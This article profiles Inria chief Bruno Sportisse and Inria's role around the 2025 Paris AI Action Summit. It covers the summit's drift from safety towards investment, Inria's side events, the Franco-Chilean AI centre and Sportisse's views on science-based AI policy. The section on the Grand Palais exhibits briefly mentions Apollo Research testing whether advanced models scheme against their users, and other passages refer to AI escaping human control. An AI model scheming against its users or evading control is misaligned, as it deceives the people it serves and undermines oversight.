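# Bruno Sportisse and Inria at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

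## Who is Bruno Sportisse, and how did the Paris summit differ from those before it?

Bruno Sportisse is a French applied mathematician who has run Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, since June 2018. In February 2025 Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. France and India co-chaired the summit. Inria, which coordinates French public research on AI, held its own events around it.

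The British government opened the summit series in 2023 with a meeting on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. In Paris, governments talked mostly about investment, jobs, energy and access to the technology. That shift is important context for anything Sportisse or Inria said at the time, but so is the job the French state had given Inria years earlier, which already leaned towards industry.

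### A career between research, ministries and companies

Sportisse trained as an engineer at the École Polytechnique and earned a doctorate in applied mathematics, on dynamical systems with very many variables. According to *Bruno Sportisse*, a biography from the French public investment bank Bpifrance, in 1999 he created a joint laboratory for the electricity company EDF and the engineering school École des Ponts to simulate the atmospheric environment. Four years later, he and Isabelle Herlin founded CLIME, an Inria research team that studied data assimilation, the practice of correcting a numerical model with real measurements, as weather forecasters do.

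From 2008 to 2012 he directed technology transfer (moving research results into companies) at Inria. Inria's biography, *Bruno Sportisse*, then lists two government posts: adviser on digital affairs and innovation to the research minister Geneviève Fioraso in 2012, and deputy chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, minister for the digital economy, in 2013. In the second post he led an interministerial innovation programme that included the launch of French Tech, the state's initiative for start-ups. He later took a senior post at Thuasne, a mid-sized medical technology company, and in 2016 began the venture that became Skopai, a start-up combining AI with natural language processing. He co-founded it with Agnès Guerraz and Éric Gaussier.

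In 2018 four ministers asked Sportisse to propose a design for a European agency for breakthrough innovation. ERCIM News reported that the French president appointed him chairman and chief executive of Inria by decree on 27 June of that year. He also sat on the board of the European Innovation Council, which backs new technology companies, from 2019 to 2023, according to Artefact's conference biography, *Bruno Sportisse*.

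Sportisse still headed Inria on 10 November 2026, when the institute and the IT company Atos announced a five-year research partnership. In the press release, which Begeek's *Atos et Inria nouent un partenariat stratégique* (2026) reproduces, he presented the deal as an example of Inria's 2018 decision to build partnerships with French companies for the sake of sovereignty and French industry. The deal fits his biographers' accounts of a career spent moving research into companies and ministries. None of them mentions work on the risks of advanced AI.

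### What the state asks of Inria

Inria dates from 1967 and depends on state funding. It does its research in project teams of ten to thirty people, who pursue a four-year programme with a good deal of autonomy and undergo a national evaluation. In the Atos announcement, Inria said it had 3,500 scientists, engineers and support workers.

Inria does more than research. Hcéres, the public body that evaluates French research institutions, found in 2023 that Inria had a determined policy on technology transfer, which it had redirected towards French industry and the creation of start-ups. Hcéres also credited Inria with supporting public policy in many strategic fields. This support involves lending expertise to ministries, both to inform decisions and to help with social, environmental, educational and industrial problems. In a presentation, Inria (2023) described it as an explicit mission since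 2014 that had grown since 2020 because public authorities expected more.

Inria also coordinates the higher education and research part of France's national AI strategy, a role it called "major" in its annual report for 2024. President Emmanuel Macron set the strategy's aim of making France a world leader in AI in March 2018. The first plan came with €1.5 billion of public money (French Economy Ministry, 2021) and paid for a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, research chairs and doctoral programmes.

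Inria's newest task is running the Program Agency, which the state created in 2024. According to Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025), the agency's mission is to develop a long-term vision for steering national programmes, bring together everyone concerned, and connect the French programmes with European ones. The agency is part of France 2030, a five-year, €54 billion investment plan to transform key sectors of the economy through innovation. By December 2025, according to Inria (2025), the agency had eight programmes supporting that plan, in AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and other fields. Two more programmes cut across these fields, one for high-risk research and one for software that supports public policy.

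This chain of command is clear on paper but has been looser in practice. An official report on programme agencies in general, available from Vie publique, the government's public information site, found that the state had announced the agencies without making clear what it expected of them. Another report on the site, about the national AI strategy, found that most measures in the phase meant to spread AI through the economy had started slowly and that governance had remained complex, though Vie publique also lists some successful coordination. So Sportisse, who was not a government spokesman, had a stake in the strategy's success and probably some room in how he presented it.

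### From Bletchley Park to Seoul to Paris

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, but the leaders had already put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety, and the event's name no longer included the word "safety". The 2025 Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

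France presented its summit as a continuation. In the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the official page on the event, the ministry wrote that the meeting would build on the advances made at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It gave the programme five themes:

- AI for the common good, which the organisers also called public interest AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
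- the global governance of AI

Safety came under trust, a broad heading that the ministry used for everything from the most extreme risks to deepfakes, fraud and the theft of personal data.

The guest list was also broad. The ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil society. A gathering of that size was unlikely to keep to the narrow technical agenda of 2023. In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), a report aired by the American broadcaster NPR, the presenter, Leila Fadel, introduced the summit as one that had begun with AI safety and was becoming "less and less about safety".

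### What the leaders signed and said

The final declaration, dated 11 February, supports this. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) sets out six priorities for its signatories. The first is to widen access to AI so as to narrow the digital divide. The second includes safety as one of seven qualities, calling for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The other four are to make innovation possible while avoiding a concentrated market, steer AI towards good effects on work, make it sustainable, and strengthen international cooperation.

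Safety also has a three-sentence paragraph, the fifth of six. The signatories said that trust and safety must advance if economies and societies are to benefit from AI. They credited Bletchley Park and Seoul with a decisive part in international cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to make AI more transparent. They named no other danger in that paragraph, and did not mention AI that helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control anywhere in the text.

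The summit produced more definite results on other subjects. Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories announced an observatory within the International Energy Agency to track AI's effects on energy, and a network of observatories to track its effects on jobs. They also restated their support for a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel, both United Nations projects. The summit still addressed governance, but it paid less attention to severe risks than earlier summits had.

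Macron took the same line more bluntly in his speech on the evening of 10 February, when he announced €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign sources, much of it for data centres. The largest single item was a €50 billion project by the Emirati fund MGX for a campus and a data centre with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, according to *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French Foreign Ministry briefing from May. Macron (2025) said in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* that France had nuclear electricity to spare, and he contrasted an American friend's "drill, baby, drill" with France's "plug, baby, plug".

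President Macron wanted Europe to simplify its rules, and offered the rebuilding of Notre-Dame as the model, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and somebody in charge. "Let's rush," he said. He promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children, but left "smart regulation" for the leaders' session the next day. He was addressing investors and entrepreneurs, but he was also the host country's president, and he closed the first day of the summit without mentioning severe risks.

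The next morning the American vice-president, JD Vance, made the break explicit, telling the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He noted that safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before, and said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. The Journal quoted his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and his next, that it would be won by building. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary European regulation.

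Much of the press took Vance's speech as an attack on the hosts, and AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) described it in its headline as a rebuke to European efforts. That is fair on regulation, but Vance and his hosts were closer on the purpose of the meeting than the headline suggests. The same AP report noted that the French organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in Europe's AI sector, and Macron had also called for speed and simpler rules. However, Macron wanted them within a European model, which Vance saw as the obstacle.

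Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration. The list published on 11 February has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China, India, Canada and Japan, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. By May the French Foreign Ministry counted 64. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security, so its refusal should not be read as a vote for innovation over safety. The American objection can best be inferred from Vance's speech, which Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, summed up as putting innovation before regulation and international accords.

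### The criticism and the organisers' reply

The main complaint was that the summit had pushed severe risks to the margin just as the technology was speeding up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity in a statement at the close and asked for more urgency about AI's growing security risks. Much the same criticism came from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence published less than two weeks earlier. The two had different interests in the question, since Amodei's company builds AI systems and Bengio is an academic who has warned about them. They were right about the declaration, which had three sentences on safety and named one category of harm.

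On 5 February, before the summit, Macron's special envoy Anne Bouverot explained its aims to the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she said Macron had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier, after Bletchley Park. She said the organisers had since aimed to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. They also had a "clear" economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, which she thought open-source software and French talent could achieve.

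Bouverot argued for this approach on the grounds that training and experiment would demystify AI and reduce the fears around it. The more people used AI, she said, the more they would see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction. Later in the hearing, she thanked a deputy for showing how the discussion had moved on from science fiction to real cases.

This is a reasonable answer to people who fear AI because they have never tried it, but a poor one to Bengio or Amodei, who worry because they know the systems well. Bouverot spoke before the declaration came out and could not have replied to their statements, but the argument about severe risks was already old. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser who spoke at the same hearing in a personal capacity, described a worldwide contest between techno-optimists and "alarmists" who stress potentially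 existential risks, but Bouverot did not take this up.

The French Foreign Ministry came closer to replying directly in its May 2025 briefing, where it wrote that France had sought to widen the scope of AI "beyond risks". The ministry also listed anticipating the most extreme risks among the questions that call for ambitious international work. The government could also point to INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI, which it had launched ten days before the summit opened. The purposes of Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI that began in Paris with €400 million, include providing safety tools, as well as supporting multilingualism, protecting children and sharing data for health and education.

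## What did Inria organise and announce around the summit?

Inria's calendar listed events for every day from 5 to 11 February 2025, and one more at the end of January. Inria ran a few of them, organised others with partners, and sent speakers or exhibits to the rest. This suggests a more modest role than the one described by Fabien Le Voyer, the director of its AI programme, who said that Inria played "a leading role in the organization of the summit". He was speaking in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview that Inria Chile posted on 7 February, when half the programme was still to come.

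| Date (2025) | Event | Inria's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Software Heritage symposium, UNESCO | Founder of the archive; Sportisse spoke | Later report |
| 5 February | Franco-British seminar on AI at work | Co-host | Later report |
| 6–7 February | Scientific conference, Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Partner and source of speakers | Later report |
| 8–9 February | Public events of the AI clusters | Initiator and local partner | Advance notices |
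| 10 February | Launch of the Franco-Chilean center | Co-founder and operator | Later report |
| 10–11 February | Exhibits at the Grand Palais | Exhibitor | Later report for the ocean project, programme for the image search |
| 11 February | Side event, École Normale Supérieure | Co-organiser | Later report |

### Open software and the GPAI centre

Inria launched the Software Heritage archive in 2015 to collect source code from many platforms, preserve it and make it public. The archive's 2025 symposium took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, and Inria Chile described it as an official side event of the summit. Sportisse gave one of the opening addresses, alongside Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO and the archive's director, Roberto Di Cosmo.

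The archive matters for AI because developers train models on code. According to Software Heritage (2025), CodeCommons, a project funded by France 2030, had started the day before the symposium. In it, Inria, the research organisation CEA and several academic partners are using the archive to build transparent datasets for training AI. The symposium's AI panel also discussed openness. Agata Ferretti of IBM said that AI was too important "to be left in the hands of the very few", and the other panellists included officials from the EU's AI Office and from the government of India, which co-chaired the summit. In January 2026 UNESCO renewed its partnership with Inria and the archive for a five-year programme on digital public goods, according to Software Heritage's *Takeaways* (2026).

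Aurélie Simard, who moderated the AI panel, runs the Paris expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body with ties to the OECD. Inria leads the centre, which, like its sister centres in Montreal and Tokyo, organises and promotes some of GPAI's projects. Le Voyer compared GPAI's ambition to that of the IPCC, the United Nations panel of climate experts. He expected the summit to bring governments and experts together around new projects, such as ones on intellectual property in generative AI or "agentic" systems that act with more autonomy. He gave no budget or date for these projects.

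### The seminar on AI at work

On 5 February, a seminar at the Economy Ministry looked at what happens when staff use AI. The Franco-British Council's *AI from the top, AI from the ground* (2025) names Inria as co-host. Two participants who added their reflections to the report wrote more cautiously of Inria's "support".

Yann Ferguson, who directs LaborIA, a joint body of Inria and the Labour Ministry that studies how AI changes work, introduced the subject. He said that employers at first led the adoption of AI, aiming to automate repetitive tasks and leave staff more time for valuable work, which should have suited both sides. Many of these projects failed because they were too complex, lacked the necessary infrastructure or did not match what workers needed. Ferguson cited consultancies and research firms that estimated that more than 80% of employer-led projects were abandoned after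 the first trial.

Since 2022, employees have increasingly brought in AI tools on their own, often without permission. Ferguson called this "shadow AI" and said half of French workers had experimented with AI. They used it to be creative as well as to save time. But he warned that unofficial use could expose data, erode knowledge, reduce contact between colleagues and make it unclear who is responsible for what. He wanted employers and staff to negotiate over AI because they expect different things from it.

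The 80% figure is second-hand, and organisers may learn something from a trial that stops early. The French tax authority, which hosted the seminar, also offered a counterexample. Its director general, Amélie Verdier, said that predictive AI scheduled a third of the checks on individuals and more than half of company audits. Management introduced that system too, but it has a narrow task and a great deal of data, and has been in use for more than ten years. Serge Abiteboul, an Inria researcher who chairs the authority's digital scientific council, still warned that AI would not solve every human and organisational problem.

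Ferguson's evidence complicates Bouverot's argument. Half the workforce had already tried AI, which had removed some of the mystery but also created new problems. Benjamin Guedj, who works at Inria and University College London, and his London colleague John Shawe-Taylor, however, understood Ferguson to mean that unofficial uses often improve the work.

Le Voyer announced that LaborIA would take this research abroad through an international network of laboratories doing fieldwork on AI and jobs. A few days later, the summit's signatories announced a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. The two may be the same project, but the fieldwork Le Voyer described goes beyond monitoring.

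### What the scientific conference said about risk

The largest event connected to Inria was "AI, Science, and Society", a conference held on 6 and 7 February at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools. More than 3,800 people attended and 94 spoke, according to IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025).

Sources disagree about Inria's role in the event, so "partner" is the safer word. Inria Chile's *The AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris* (2025) called Inria a co-organiser, while Le Voyer credited Institut Polytechnique, working through Hi! PARIS, an AI cluster that Inria co-founded with Institut Polytechnique and two other institutions. Inria had influence over the content because Michael Jordan chaired the scientific committee. Jordan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had also joined an Inria team in Paris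 on a chair that the Inria Foundation runs with industry. IP Paris' *AI Action Summit Conference* named Éric Moulines of the École Polytechnique as his co-chair for the event.

Jordan argued that society should regulate AI systems "at the level of their equilibria, not at the level of the underlying algorithms". In economics, an equilibrium is when nobody gains by changing course alone. A regulator worried about pricing software would therefore look at the prices that emerge when many sellers' programs and many buyers react to one another, and spend less time on any one program's code. This suits markets and online platforms, where the harm comes from the whole pattern of behaviour. It is less helpful with a model that could show one person how to make a weapon, because a single use would be enough to cause the harm.

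Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, wanted to "go beyond mere AI safety" and design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy. She rejected both technocratic and purely capitalist ways of governing AI, whereas the French Foreign Ministry, which later talked of going "beyond risks", wanted to make room for investment and access. Most of the scientists favoured open and transparent models, so that a few large companies would not hold too much power. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute also said that engineers and companies should not be left to decide on AI alone.

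Speakers also discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. IP Paris described the debate as intense, yet reported a consensus that such AI did not exist and might never exist in its classical definition. People who believed that in February 2025 had less reason to worry about losing control of AI. They had more reason to worry about problems that were already visible, and these took up much of the programme:

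- the concentration of power in a few companies
- the energy that large models consume
- the effects on jobs and growth, where Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said that technology needed the support of education and public investment

IP Paris, one of the organisers, mentioned no discussion of AI-assisted weapons or of systems escaping human control in its summary of the two full days, though somebody may well have raised them. The scientists and the politicians had both moved away from the agenda of Bletchley Park, but the scientists talked about other harms while Macron and Vance talked about growth.

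Inria's own researchers mostly presented technical work. Francis Bach spoke about improving diffusion models, which generate images. *Join us at AI Action Summit 6-7/02/2025 at Ecole Polytechnique* (2025), a notice from the REDEEM research project, announced a session on trustworthy AI and a poster by Batiste Le Bars of Inria. Le Bars studied how to train a model across many machines without a central server, and found that the resulting model could handle new data as well as a centrally trained one.

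### A weekend for the public

Le Voyer said Inria had initiated public events for 8 and 9 February, which France's nine AI clusters would organise with strong participation from Inria's regional centres. A cluster is a university-led consortium of research bodies and other partners. On the Riviera, for example, the science centre Terra Numerica planned a free day of workshops and demonstrations for Saturday 8 February, with the local cluster and Inria centre as partners, according to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025).

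Inria's Lille centre led a similar event, a morning of talks by researchers and a start-up founder on the place of AI in society. CRIStAL's *Responsible and sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a notice from a Lille computer science laboratory, presented it as timed to coincide with the summit. These announcements do not indicate how many people came.

### Exhibits at the Grand Palais

Inria contributed to at least three of the 35 "Convergence IA" challenges, short projects that the state selected to show AI being applied to social problems. In one, the company Probabl set up a certificate for data scientists in the public sector. Inria created Probabl to modernise scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that is among the most widely used of its kind. Candidates could prepare with a free online course from Inria and had until the end of January to take the exam. *France 2030*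 (2025), a list of results from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, which runs the plan of that name, confirms that the certificate existed but does not give the number of people who passed.

Another challenge produced a search engine for historical images, which Inria built with INA (the national audiovisual archive) and the BnF (the national library). The software finds illustrations inside digitised documents and sorts them by content, colour and type, so people can search by keyword or visual similarity. The partners had a demonstrator by 10 February, and the full system is meant to cover hundreds of millions of pages and tens of millions of pictures. The companies Owkin and Servier were still launching another challenge, on glioblastoma, a deadly brain cancer. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement counted Inria researchers among the more than 130 experts involved in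 that challenge.

The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's advance programme, *France 2030 & IA* (2025), scheduled the image search for a stand at the Grand Palais from noon to 2.30 p.m. on 10 February. The same stand was assigned earlier that morning to Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests whether advanced models can scheme against their users. The state's showcase therefore included some work on severe risks, although Inria's own entries were about skills and archives.

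Inria Chile had its own stand at the Grand Palais for OcéanIA, a project that uses AI to study the ocean's role in climate change. The project involves more than 20 people from eight French and Chilean institutions. The summit's organisers and the Paris Peace Forum chose it as one of 50 public interest projects from more than 770 applications. Inria Chile later confirmed that its team had shown the project on both days of the summit.

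### The Franco-Chilean center

The Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence was Inria's most substantial announcement of the week. Chile's science ministry and Inria had founded it by agreement in November 2024, at a ceremony with Presidents Gabriel Boric and Emmanuel Macron. Inria Chile's *The Chilean Ministry of Science and Inria announce the creation* (2024) lists the Center's aims, which include joint research on subjects such as oceans, renewable energy and astronomy, and exchanges of researchers and students. Inria Chile operates the Center, and Nayat Sánchez-Pi directs both.

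The launch took place at the Chilean embassy in Paris on 10 February, before more than a hundred people. The advance programme had promised the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste. In the event a senior official from the ministry, Corinne Borel, gave the French government's welcome, after Sportisse and the Chilean science minister, Aisén Etcheverry. Sánchez-Pi then announced five priorities for 2025, which Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) set out:

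- a joint project on AI evaluation and security with INESIA, the new French evaluation institute
- a project on generative AI for languages with little digital text
- a way to share French and Chilean computing power and open-source software
- more research internships in both directions
- a first Franco-Chilean AI summit, in Chile, before the end of the year

The next afternoon Inria Chile, Inria and the Chilean ministry held an official side event at the École Normale Supérieure, a university in Paris. More than 60 people came, according to Inria Chile's *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI* (2025). The speakers explained the previous day's plans without adding to them. Sportisse called for public policies based on science. Etcheverry described the Center as a vehicle for companies and universities as well as scientists, open to the rest of Latin America and to Europe. Thibaut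 Kleiner of the European Commission said that Europe and Chile agreed that technology should serve people, not manipulate or control them.

Since then, the Center's clearest results have been in research exchange. Its main tool for this is the Associate Team, a three-year project that an Inria group and a foreign group design together. The Center opened a call for new teams in August 2025, and in April 2026 Inria Chile (2026) announced two that would run until 2028. RAISGATE uses game theory to model a defender who must anticipate attackers, and its researchers want to apply this approach to wildfires and to AI systems attacked with malicious data. MULTIMEDIAT is developing conversational agents to mediate political debates.

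These are real projects, but the programme is much older than the Center. Inria has funded 39 Associate Teams in Chile since 2012. Ten were active in April 2026, as in May 2025, when Inria Chile (2025) noted that this equalled the 2022 record. By this measure, the Center has kept the partnership at its peak but has not expanded it.

The five priorities have fewer visible results. RAISGATE comes closest to the project on evaluation and security because it deals partly with attacks on AI, but it is a study in applied mathematics and does not involve INESIA. The Franco-Chilean summit may not have happened. It does not appear in Inria Chile's list of news on French partnerships, which runs to June 2026 and includes a gathering at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris and a visit from French diplomats. A list of headlines is weak evidence, but Inria Chile is unlikely to have left out its own flagship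 event.

The Center has also revised its research priorities. In April 2025, Sánchez-Pi was still presenting the six areas of the founding agreement, which began with AI evaluation and ended with support for public policy. Inria Chile's *The 2027 call for the Associate Teams Program is now open* (2026) lists five, including "Safe AI" and "AI Adoption", and does not name evaluation or public policy among them. Research teams had until 15 October 2026 to apply, and Inria plans to choose among them in early 2027.

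## What role did Sportisse give science in governing AI?

Sportisse's only known remarks of any length from the summit week come from a side event at the École Normale Supérieure on 11 February 2025. He was brief, since Inria and its partners had one hour for six speakers and a moderator. Inria Chile quoted him as saying that "action is very important" at the AI Action Summit, and that the Franco-Chilean center was in the same spirit. He also said that AI goes beyond science and technology and has a major impact on society. He wanted international conversations and public policies to be "science-based", because "this is a fast-evolving field".

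He gave no other reason and did not explain what a science-based policy would look like. His earlier statements give some detail, but most date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT led heads of state to take up AI.

### How far the argument goes

The following reasoning is an inference, not Sportisse's own words. AI affects the whole of society, so governments have to make decisions about it. The field moves fast and officials' knowledge soon goes out of date, but researchers follow it for a living. Governments should therefore consult researchers before making policy, and should do so together because people use the same systems in many countries.

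The weak point is that research is slow too. A careful study of an AI model can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. A government that wanted to base its policy on science would need permanent staff to test new systems, enough computing power to do so, and rules that it could revise when the results changed. INESIA, the new evaluation institute, could supply some of this, but outside testers also need access to the models, which they often have to request from the companies that make them.

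Researchers can also answer only some of the questions with evidence. Suppose a hospital wants software to read scans. On one setting, it misses 2 cancers in every 100 and sends 15 healthy people in every 100 for needless further tests. On another, it misses 5 cancers in every 100 and sends only 5 healthy people in every 100. Researchers can measure these rates and check whether they hold for other hospitals and patients, but they cannot prove that one setting is right, because that depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless test. Their expertise also does not entitle them to decide whether the doctor, the hospital, the ministry or the patient should choose.

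Severe risks are even harder to assess, because nobody can measure the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as a model that gives real help with making a weapon, but governments must then decide how much evidence they want before they act. A government that waits for proof of harm and one that demands proof of safety could both call their policies science-based. Science also does not settle which risks governments should deal with first. Scientists disagreed about priorities that week. Bengio stressed severe risks, while the Institut Polytechnique conference stressed more visible harms.

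### Who decides, in his statements of 2021

Sportisse had drawn a similar line between evidence and politics in March 2021, when he testified to a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty (Assemblée nationale, *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse*, 2021). One of his examples was software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. He called the question of when it replaces the doctor in part of the job eminently political, and said the country should settle it after a debate. But he thought France could answer it properly only if it mastered the technology and involved French and European companies. Later he said that society would make the trade-offs, according to how much it valued strategic autonomy.

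Digital sovereignty usually means a country's control over the digital technology it depends on, but Sportisse also included the values on which a digital society rests and the technical standards that govern it. His example was the free software toolboxes that developers use to build AI. Facebook had a key role in PyTorch and Google in TensorFlow, while Inria had developed scikit-learn. Anyone can use the code, but he argued that whoever controls a toolbox can steer the developers, training courses and companies that grow up around it. If he was right, a country that only writes laws will be acting after others have already made many of the decisions.

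The inquiry's rapporteur, Philippe Latombe, asked whether health algorithms needed an approval system like the one for medicines. Sportisse replied that "trustworthy AI" meant certified, proved and validated algorithms. He wanted certification to cover the whole chain from data to result, because the algorithms change as they learn from new data. Unlike an approved medicine, a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the version that passed the test. He did not say how often to repeat the certification.

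He also wanted trusted third parties, standards and a legal framework, but warned that overly rigid rules could stop innovation before it started. He gave this warning a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and almost four years before Macron and Vance complained about regulation at the Paris summit.

People need to understand the trade-offs if society is to make them. This was Sportisse's main subject in *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*, an interview he gave the same year to the Conseil national du numérique, a government advisory body. To control their "digital destiny", he said, people must understand what is going on, for instance with the data in a health app, and have a real choice of tools. He thought convenience had led people into a kind of voluntary servitude, and that to get out of it they needed some scientific culture,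 including a grasp of risk and uncertainty.

This is a greater demand on the public than Bouverot made in 2025, when she argued that using AI would demystify it. A person can use an app every day without learning what happens to the data. Sportisse also asked more of the experts. He said they held only part of the knowledge, since law and everyday use mattered too, and he wanted them to contribute with humility rather than explain the world to the ignorant.

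The interview also helps explain why he stressed action. He told the Conseil national du numérique that experience from a real project had far more effect than an opinion piece denouncing the state of things. One example he gave was Regalia, a project in which Inria was building software to help the state regulate online platforms. He said regulators needed algorithms to monitor algorithms. They also had to be able to explain the results to citizens, for example by showing what happens when someone books a hotel room online or when software sets an employee's working hours.

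He took up the same theme in an article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, written around the time of GPAI's November 2021 summit in Paris. He wrote that good laws were essential, but that the authorities could enforce them only with up-to-date technical tools. He feared that states would lose control of their core functions, that society would undergo the changes without public debate, and that a few groups would end up in charge.

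His answer was partly international. GPAI then had 18 member countries, and he wrote that its experts were building a consensus on good practice and on rules for ethical, responsible and sustainable AI. He wanted a similar multilateral framework for every field of digital technology. His other model was the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web and whose European branch he chaired. These two models are the closest he came to describing the "science-based conversations" he called for in 2025. But he also wanted digital technology to conform to the values of "our societies", and agreement is easier among countries that already share those values. China was not a member of GPAI, though it signed the Paris declaration.

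### The StopCovid precedent

Sportisse had already tried to put this division of labour into practice. In April 2020 the French government announced StopCovid, a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19, and gave Inria the lead. In *« Contact tracing »*, Sportisse (2020) explained the design that Inria had published with the German research organisation Fraunhofer. He wrote that a state chooses whether to use such a system, and that scientists have a responsibility to give the state the means to choose.

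The design, called ROBERT, worked in four steps:

1. Each phone received a set of temporary codes and typically changed code every 15 minutes.
2. Phones that came close to each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth and stored them.
3. A user who tested positive could send a central server the codes that the phone had collected, but not the phone's own codes.
4. Other phones regularly asked the server whether their own codes were on its list, and could then warn their owners.

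In a rival approach, the server sent the codes of infected users to every phone, and each phone looked for matches itself.

Sportisse was careful about the medical evidence. He cited a simulation by Christophe Fraser's team at Oxford, which modeled a city of a million people over 250 days and varied the share who used the app from 0 to 80%. He summarized the result as one infection prevented for every one or two downloads. But he added that many factors could change this result, that Bluetooth was not designed to measure distance, and that knowledge of how the virus spread had many gaps. He also invited other scientists to look for flaws in the protocol.

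Sportisse was less careful about privacy. He promised that nobody, "not even the state", would have access to the list of people who had tested positive or to their social interactions. A few weeks later, the Académie des sciences' *Traçage numérique* (2020) compared ROBERT with DP-3T, a decentralised rival. It found that outsiders could more easily find out who was infected with DP-3T, but that anyone with access to ROBERT's server could learn something about whom infected people had met, which is hard to reconcile with Sportisse's promise. Véronique Cortier, a public researcher in computer security, later quoted the promise in a talk contrasting StopCovid's claims with reality, and commented "Really?!" in her slides (Cortier, 2021).

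Researchers had found the weakness of each design, but choosing between them depended on whether people had more to fear from the authority that ran the server or from a hacker. Sportisse wrote that Inria and its European partners did not always agree on which attacker was more likely. Yet he dismissed the argument over centralised and decentralised systems as lacking scientific rigour, and contrasted verifiable analysis with ideology. He was right that the labels proved little, since both designs used a server. But when Inria designed the protocol, before the state had chosen anything, it made a political judgement about whom to trust. The same can happen in AI evaluation, where the people who design a test decide which failures to look for.

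### After the summit

Sportisse's next substantial text after the summit was his editorial for Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), published in June 2025. He wrote that Inria's main mission was to contribute to the nation's digital sovereignty through research and innovation. He wanted digital technology to help solve political, democratic, economic and climate crises, and to open up possibilities that "our society" must keep under its control, in line with its values. He mentioned neither AI nor the summit, so his remark about control applies to digital technology in general.

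Inria used similar language as an institution that December. Its presentation *La recherche et l'innovation pour la souveraineté numérique* (2025) described mastering digital technology as an imperative and as the mission the state had given it. In April 2026 Sportisse helped present a Franco-German report on industrial AI, according to Institut Mines-Télécom's *Franco-German dialogue between AI industry leaders*, which does not quote him. Sovereignty was also his theme in the Atos announcement that November. All of this is consistent with what he said in Paris, but he did not develop the idea of science-based policy further.

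He did not discuss catastrophic risks, AI escaping human control, or alignment (getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend) in any of these statements, which date from 2020 to 2026. In 2021 he feared that states would lose control to a few powerful groups. His silence on the other risks is not evidence that he considers them small, since several of the texts were about different subjects and he may have discussed these risks elsewhere.

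### Expertise and institutional interest

The head of a state research institute stands to gain when governments rely more on research. Inria's deputy chief executive for administration, Benoît Laroche de Roussane, said in the annual report that its staff numbers had already risen by more than 30% and its spending by more than 40% between 2018 and 2024, which he took as a sign of the state's confidence. Inria Chile described the summit as an opportunity for Inria to emphasise the importance of public research.

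Sportisse also had a stake in his 2021 testimony to the Assemblée nationale. When he said that France must go on supporting scikit-learn, he was asking for support for Inria's own software. At the same hearing, he warned that the public money on offer for digital technology was colossal. He said politicians had to be able to tell opportunistic bids for funding from a coordinated, long-term commitment, and it is fair to apply that test to Inria too.

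The case for public researchers is still strong because companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in how regulators see their products and employ many of the people who understand those products best. Sportisse told the deputies that the academic strength of some technology companies matched or exceeded that of many countries. If those companies hired all the researchers, he said, France could not stay in the race. France would also have few people left to check the companies' claims. A public researcher usually has no stake in the sales of the system being tested and can publish an unwelcome result.

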